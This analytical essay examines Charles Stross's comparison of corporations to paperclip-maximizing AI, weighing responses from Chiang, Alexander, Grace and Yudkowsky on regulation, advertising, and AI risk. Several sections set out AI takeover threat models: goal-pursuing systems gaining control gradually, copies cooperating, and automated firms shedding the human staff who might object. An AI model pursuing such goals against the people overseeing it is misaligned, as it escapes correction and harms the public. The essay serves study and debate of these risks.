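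The invented firm shows why a rule can work when good intentions don't. A single firm that stops dumping waste falls below the threshold of 1.8 million and goes out of business. A law that stops every firm from dumping removes the extra money that had raised the threshold, so the harmless method becomes viable again. The same reasoning applies to a carmaker that fears losing sales if it charges for safety features its rivals leave out. But a carmaker with some money to spare could evidently do better than the law required. Volvo began fitting three-point seat belts in 1959 and let its competitors use the patent, and Mercedes was selling cars with crumple zones by the same year.

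Stross describes two ways that regulatory capture does harm. Officials who come from an industry may dismantle the safeguards that protect the public, or they may raise barriers that keep new companies out. These have opposite effects on the pressure to maximize. Weaker safeguards bring the harmful methods back. Barriers shield established companies from competition, so they could behave better, although nothing makes them do so.

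Ajit Pai is a weaker example of regulatory capture than Stross suggests. Pai had left Verizon in 2003, fourteen years before he led the vote against net neutrality, and big business was on both sides of the issue, since large internet companies such as Google and Netflix had supported the rules he abolished. A Democratic majority on the Federal Communications Commission restored the rules in 2024 and a court struck them down the following year, so party politics and the courts explain at least as much here as capture does. Stross also says that industries sometimes fight "legal duels", which describes such cases better.

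His argument about regulatory lag is stronger, though he overstates the lag. He calculates that the cookie rule came nearly a century late in web years by applying Tim Berners-Lee's five-to-one ratio, an observation from 1995, to every year up to 2011. If the web had kept up that pace only until 2000 and then changed at an ordinary rate, a rule due in 1996 would have been 31 web years late (four years times five, plus eleven). A 2002 European Union directive had also already required websites to tell visitors about cookies. The change that took effect in 2011 required them to ask for consent.

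Uber shows better why a late ruling matters. Stross says Uber subsidized its drivers to put competing firms out of business, and a taxi driver can go hungry during the eight years a court takes to rule. In the terms of the invented firm, the subsidy raised the threshold for everyone else, and a ruling in 2017 could not bring back the firms that had already closed. But Uber also contradicts the claim that a company must make money or die. Investors kept it alive while it lost billions of dollars, and it didn't report a full-year operating profit until 2023. If a company's investors are patient, its threshold can be below zero for a long time.

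### The web that advertising paid for

The mistake that Stross traces to 1995 began with a technical assumption. The web of 1994 carried little advertising, and nobody knew how to pay for a larger one. People thought that setting up a connection over a modem cost too much to make charging a fraction of a cent per page practical, so websites showed banner advertisements and hoped visitors would click on them and buy something.

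Stross argues that limited attention drove what followed. A week has only 168 hours, and an advertisement for dog biscuits is wasted on a cat owner. To earn more from the same hours, the industry had to learn who people were and what they liked, so it combined advertising with search and then with social networks. Facebook and Twitter selected whatever held people's attention, pleasant or not, and a public hanging in Iran may hold it better than a couple kissing.

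The essay's most convincing example of a maximizer is software that ranks posts by how long they are likely to keep someone reading. The program has one number to increase and no other goal. The company that runs it has several goals and can change what the program maximizes.

Doctorow doubts that advertising was the original mistake. In his Boing Boing post he argues that if people had paid for the web through micropayments, companies would have found ways to extract more of them, with equally toxic results. He blames financial deregulation, which he says made the internet boom the first test of treating corporate growth as the greatest virtue. Stross replies in the essay that Doctorow is "entirely right" but calls the question chicken-and-egg, because without deregulated finance there would have been no commercial web to spoil. He also recalls that venture capital was hard to find outside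 a few places like Silicon Valley until late 1998, so demand rather than capital started the boom.

One of Stross's own examples supports Doctorow. Stross names Zynga, the maker of the game FarmVille, as a company that exists only because human reward systems are easy to exploit. Zynga earned most of its money from players' small purchases of virtual goods, which is very close to the system that the web's builders rejected. Advertising may have made the competition for attention worse, but it wasn't necessary for that competition to exist.

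### The four forecasts

Stross expected four harms from new AI, the first of which was propaganda aimed at individual voters. He says that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used deep learning on Facebook and Twitter data to find persuadable people in important districts, then sent them messages on the issues they cared about most. When a commenter on his blog asked whether the company was really a ramshackle scam, Stross answered that it hardly mattered, because a working version would soon appear. This makes his forecast difficult to test, since a failure in 2016 wouldn't count against it. On MetaFilter, another reader reported that acquaintances in political advertising doubted the approach would have much effect even if done right.

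In his second forecast, about fake video, he said that within a decade almost anyone would be able to make a realistic video in which someone they disliked did something horrible. By late 2025, phone apps could generate convincing clips from a typed sentence. He also said that by 2027 nobody would be able to believe any video without a cryptographic signature tying it to the camera that shot it. With 2027 a few weeks away, this looks too strong. People have always been able to fake written reports, and readers cope, imperfectly, by asking who published a report and whether anyone else saw the same thing, which they can also ask about a video.

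The third was software that learns how to make apps addictive. Stross's example was Dopamine Labs, a startup that sold tools that could strengthen a habit or help break it, and he acknowledged that its founders seemed to have scruples. He had been harsher in November 2017, a few weeks before the talk, when he said that this kind of technology should be a crime everywhere, although he generally opposed banning technologies. The programmer Simon Willison preserved that remark.

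Stross's last example was a game that rewards players for attacking people in the street. He based the idea on things that already existed, including Girls Around Me, a 2011 app that showed men the location and social media profiles of nearby single women. One commenter on Stross's blog accepted everything up to the final sentence, but asked what corporation would want its users to commit violence. Others suggested arms manufacturers and newspapers that call for wars. Stross conceded that existing corporations have no interest in massacring their customers, but said plenty of them sell tools for killing foreigners.

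The commenter had found a real gap in Stross's argument. Stross writes that the game directs its players against "whoever the app developer hates", and a few sentences later that the developer is only a paperclip maximizer, which would not hate anyone. A paperclip maximizer would build this game only if violence were more profitable than the harmless versions of the same product, and Stross gives no reason to think that it would be. When the first questioner in Leipzig asked whether the future was really so bleak, Stross gave a different explanation, saying that about 3% of people are sociopaths or psychopaths "who spoil everything for the other 97%".

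## What the comparison shows about the risk from AI

People who accept that corporations resemble the paperclip machine disagree about what follows. Some conclude that fear of AI is misplaced, because the runaway machine is the corporation, which is already here. Others treat the fear as projection by business leaders, who imagine an AI that behaves like their own companies. The most alarming conclusion is that corporations are a precedent, and that if people have struggled to restrain slow artificial agents with bad goals, they will struggle more with fast ones. This view is inconsistent with calling the fear misplaced, because a precedent for AI going wrong is a reason to fear AI.

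Stross told his audience that new kinds of AI would warp society even more badly than corporations had, and that bringing them under control was urgent. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018), a reading list for programmers, wrongly summed up the essay as advice not to worry about AI because corporations are "already the runaway artificial entity with a single goal". Stross had invited this misreading by dismissing the singularity near the start and joking that an AI with a human-like mind would sit on the sofa all day watching the Super Bowl. A listener who took AI risk to mean superintelligence could easily think he had dismissed the whole subject.

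Stross argues that corporations set a precedent for AI, and he expects regulation to fail even more badly against "true AIs" than it has against corporations. He also makes the sweeping claim that corporations have captured the democratic institutions that date from after 1917, and that the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump were largely protests against governments that served them. The votes are weak evidence of harm by corporations, because voters had many other reasons, and Trump had campaigned on cutting the regulation of business.

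### Fear as projection

Stross calls Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", meaning that Musk doesn't notice the likeness between AI and corporations. In his post on Boing Boing, Doctorow credits Stross with the stronger claim that captains of industry fear AI because they project onto computers their fear of the businesses they "nominally command". Musk could miss the likeness even if his fear of AI came from somewhere else. Stross also told the audience in Leipzig that he was picking on Musk only as the opinionated billionaire of the moment, and would have chosen Steve Jobs in 2007 or Bill Gates in 1997.

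In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that most people find this absurd, but technologists find it plausible because they are used to companies that behave that way. He argues that a superintelligence might as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems that nobody can follow, but Silicon Valley imagines something like a startup, which grows exponentially and destroys its competitors.

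In Chiang's view, both the strawberry machine and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. The people in charge of corporations presumably have it, but under capitalism they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang rejects the idea that the warnings about AI are a deliberate distraction from such conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain from the distraction, was complacent about AI. He concludes that the fears are probably sincere, but that they reveal only technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

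Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) put this more bluntly in its headline, which called Musk's fear a projection of "his repressed terror of runaway corporations". The next day, an economist objected in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) that the argument undermines itself. If technologists fear AI because of what they have seen corporations do, the way to reassure them is to show that corporations are less powerful than they think. Chiang instead spends much of the article arguing that Google, Facebook and Amazon are out of control. He finds it ironic that anyone hopes to give AI human goals when society has failed to teach corporations ethics, but that failure is a reason to expect trouble from AI. A commenter suggested that AI might be easier to make ethical than a company run by people. That may be true, but then we can learn little about AI from companies.

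The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that the man-made kind will never exist. To answer the charge of projection, he describes a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easily anyone can find a resemblance between a theory and the people who hold it, Alexander explains black holes as the invention of physicists whose departments suck up the universities' money. He adds that the theory of AI risk didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked it out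 before the technology billionaires took it up.

Alexander doesn't discuss Stross, but one of his readers did in the comments. The reader pointed out that Stross neither calls fear of AI absurd nor accuses anyone of projection, and uses corporations as a historical template for what AI might do. That is a fair defense of Stross's main argument, but it doesn't cover his treatment of the singularity. There he finds original sin and Satan in the story and decides that what looks like a religion probably is one. This is the same search for resemblances. A forecast of an epidemic can resemble the plagues of Egypt and still be right. Stross's better reason for dismissing the singularity was that he saw little evidence of self-directed AI in 2017, though such evidence can change.

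Alexander accepts much of the comparison. He says that evolution, corporations and future AIs are all optimizers, and that corporations and AIs may both know what people value without caring about it. Facebook "knows" through its employees that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This is also a good answer to Chiang's point about insight. The strawberry machine might understand that people would object, much as a tobacco company understands that smoking causes lung cancer, and still have no motive to stop.

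In a talk in November 2023, Stross explained billionaires' ideas about the future without appealing to projection. He argued that billionaires who had grown up on science fiction were trying to make it real. He apologized on behalf of science fiction writers for the "Torment Nexus", an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the invention a famous novel warned against. If he is right about where billionaires got their hopes, their fears could also have come from science fiction.

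### Why corporations haven't destroyed the world

Corporations have been around for centuries, and humanity is richer and more numerous than when they began. In 2022, the AI researcher Katja Grace raised this as an objection to the basic case for existential risk from AI, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. That case is roughly that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of the goals they might have would lead to a future about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that systems that capable could take control, either quickly or by gradually gathering resources.

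Grace rewrites the case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Maximizing revenue may serve a company well until it is powerful enough to do so in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations can do things far beyond any individual so, by this argument, they will keep gaining power until people have none. These steps seem about as sound as the ones about AI, yet hardly anyone believes the conclusion. One might answer that corporations contain people who rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace says that the argument about AI then has to mention those features and show that AI would differ.

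She was objecting to the case for AI catastrophe, but her objection also applies to Stross's use of corporations as a precedent. If the record of corporations is evidence about AI, all of it counts, including the long stretches in which they made useful things and obeyed most laws. An earlier essay, Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, reaches a comforting conclusion without relying on Stross. It argues that corporations are sociopaths and have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, so life among sentient machines will probably be nothing like the films.

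The record is less comforting if it includes governments, which are larger and more powerful than any company. They have built enough nuclear weapons to kill much of humanity and have come close to using them by mistake. Companies have no nuclear weapons, partly because no government would allow it.

### Speed, copies, staff and ability

Grace's objection fails if AI would lack the traits that have kept corporations in check. Yudkowsky set out the differences between the two in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment.

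A corporation can do more work than one person but cannot think faster than the people in it. An insurer with ten thousand clerks can settle ten thousand claims in a day, but hiring more clerks won't settle a difficult claim in a minute. Lawmakers sometimes succeed in restraining corporations partly because neither side can think faster than the other. Stross mentions two successful bans, on the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer and on lead in gasoline. Chemists warned about the refrigerants in 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Both products did their damage over decades, and lead still did enormous harm before it was banned. A law that takes thirteen years would be useless against an agent that could do as much damage in a month. But fast thinking doesn't speed up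 everything. In one scenario that Grace sketches, science becomes extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which don't include medicine.

Copying matters at least as much. General Motors ran a factory jointly with Toyota from 1984 and still struggled for years to reproduce Toyota's methods in its other plants, because much of what makes an organization good is in people's habits. Software can be copied without this difficulty. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the example of a Google with a million AI engineers, each with the skills and judgment of its best human engineers. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Yudkowsky expects a paperclip machine's copies to cooperate perfectly, but that depends on their goal. Copies that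 all wanted more paperclips would have nothing to fight about, while copies that each wanted money for themselves might compete like any other companies.

Human staff restrain a corporation even when they don't intend to. Yudkowsky imagines a company that successfully assassinates a rival's chief executive. The company would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the killing would risk prison, so they have a strong reason to refuse. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. An AI that shared the company's goal would have no private life to protect. Stross's remedy for manipulative app design also works only while humans write the software. When a questioner in Leipzig asked about movements against such design, he said that activists should remind developers that they are human beings and have to be humane.

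The limit on ability is harder to judge. AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and finds that corporations come closest to the collective kind. They do best when they can divide a job into parts. In a 2019 talk at the University of Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence*, Stross gave the example of the Boeing 787, an airliner with millions of parts that no single engineer could design. He doubted that Boeing had a mind, but said it worked as a rule-based AI system with drives like those of a living thing. Yudkowsky also uses Boeing's aircraft as an example of superhuman work, but contrasts it with games of strategy. A company playing Go in 2010 could have hired the strongest player available, but it couldn't have played much better than that person. Garry Kasparov won his chess game against "the World", a large crowd that chose its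 moves by internet vote.

Adding people helps little with a problem that can't be divided among them. Suppose that the quality of people's ideas is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that a company asks a group of people for one idea each and uses the best. The best idea averages about 123 with ten people, about 149 with a thousand, and about 173 with a million. Going from a thousand people to a million adds about as much as going from one person to ten.

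Even this is generous, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that someone in charge recognizes the best idea. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong that makes the comparison without mentioning Stross, describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. Boeing was an unfortunate example in December 2019, because regulators had grounded its 737 MAX that March after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor had set off an automatic system that pushed the nose down. A Boeing engineer had asked about the system's reliance on one sensor in 2015.

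An AI might not have this ceiling, but Grace points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a competent adult, and forks are already nearly as good as they can be. In a contest, both sides may improve, so verdicts might change little if brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defense lawyers. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how much room for improvement there is in business strategy or politics, which is still an open question.

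These differences largely answer Grace, but they weaken Stross's argument. The claim that AI is dangerous because it is faster, easier to copy, free of human staff and potentially much smarter relies on how AI differs from a corporation. The corporate record then supports a more modest claim, that agents with goals of their own will lobby, evade rules and exploit delays even when they are slow and staffed by people. It doesn't show how much worse a fast one would be, and it doesn't support O'Reilly's summary. Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

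### When companies hand over their work

In 2017 Stross saw little sign of "human-like, self-directed" AI and thought nobody wanted it except some "freaks in university cognitive science departments". By late 2026, companies were using AI agents that take an instruction in ordinary language, plan the work, operate other software and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agents are not much like human minds, so he was right about "human-like". He was wrong about "self-directed", although people still set most of the tasks, and more clearly wrong that almost nobody would want such AI.

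Stross should have seen from his own theory that corporations would want AI that could replace workers. In Edinburgh he said that corporations gain efficiency when they replace "fallible and fragile human components" with machines. Willison (2025) quotes Doctorow, who says AI companies sell this to investors by telling them that a boss can fire a worker, keep half the salary and give the other half to the AI company. The passage comes from *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI* (Pluralistic), a speech at the University of Washington. Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" to mean a person who has to serve as a machine's assistant, which is close to what Stross meant by calling employees replaceable cells. Doctorow doubts that AI can do the jobs, but that doubt has become hard to sustain for programming.

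An interview in Salon (2026) adds a reason why the companies selling AI need such a story. A share is a claim on future earnings, so when a firm has saturated its market and stops growing, its shares suddenly fall to a small fraction of their former value. Managers therefore have a strong motive to promise a new source of growth, even if their private aims are more modest.

Suppose an insurer decides to reject every doubtful claim. With two hundred clerks, it must write a memo, hold training sessions and deal with complaints, and after a few months one of the clerks may take the memo to a newspaper. With AI agents, a manager changes one instruction in the morning and the new rule applies to every claim by the afternoon, with perhaps three people aware of it. The insurer is no longer slow, and it has lost most of the staff who might have objected. But the manager can reverse the rule just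 as quickly, and a regulator with access to the system could test it on a thousand invented claims, which nobody can do with two hundred clerks.

Automation therefore makes Stross's comparison more accurate than when he made it, because it removes the features that distinguished corporations from the machine. Alexander had described an extreme form of this process in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), more than a year before the Leipzig talk. He imagined companies with no people in them trading with one another, as in a strategy game where players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. As AI takes over that work, the need disappears, and people could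 lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Amber makes a similar point in *Nightfall* about systems that end up reallocating the people in their way.

A commenter on Alexander's reply to Chiang argued that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so the way society governs companies is already part of the problem of AI risk. Some relevant laws exist. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires every director to be human. Manfred Macx's sixteen thousand companies, with only one another as directors, would be illegal in both places. But a director who approves whatever the agents put in front of her would satisfy either law.
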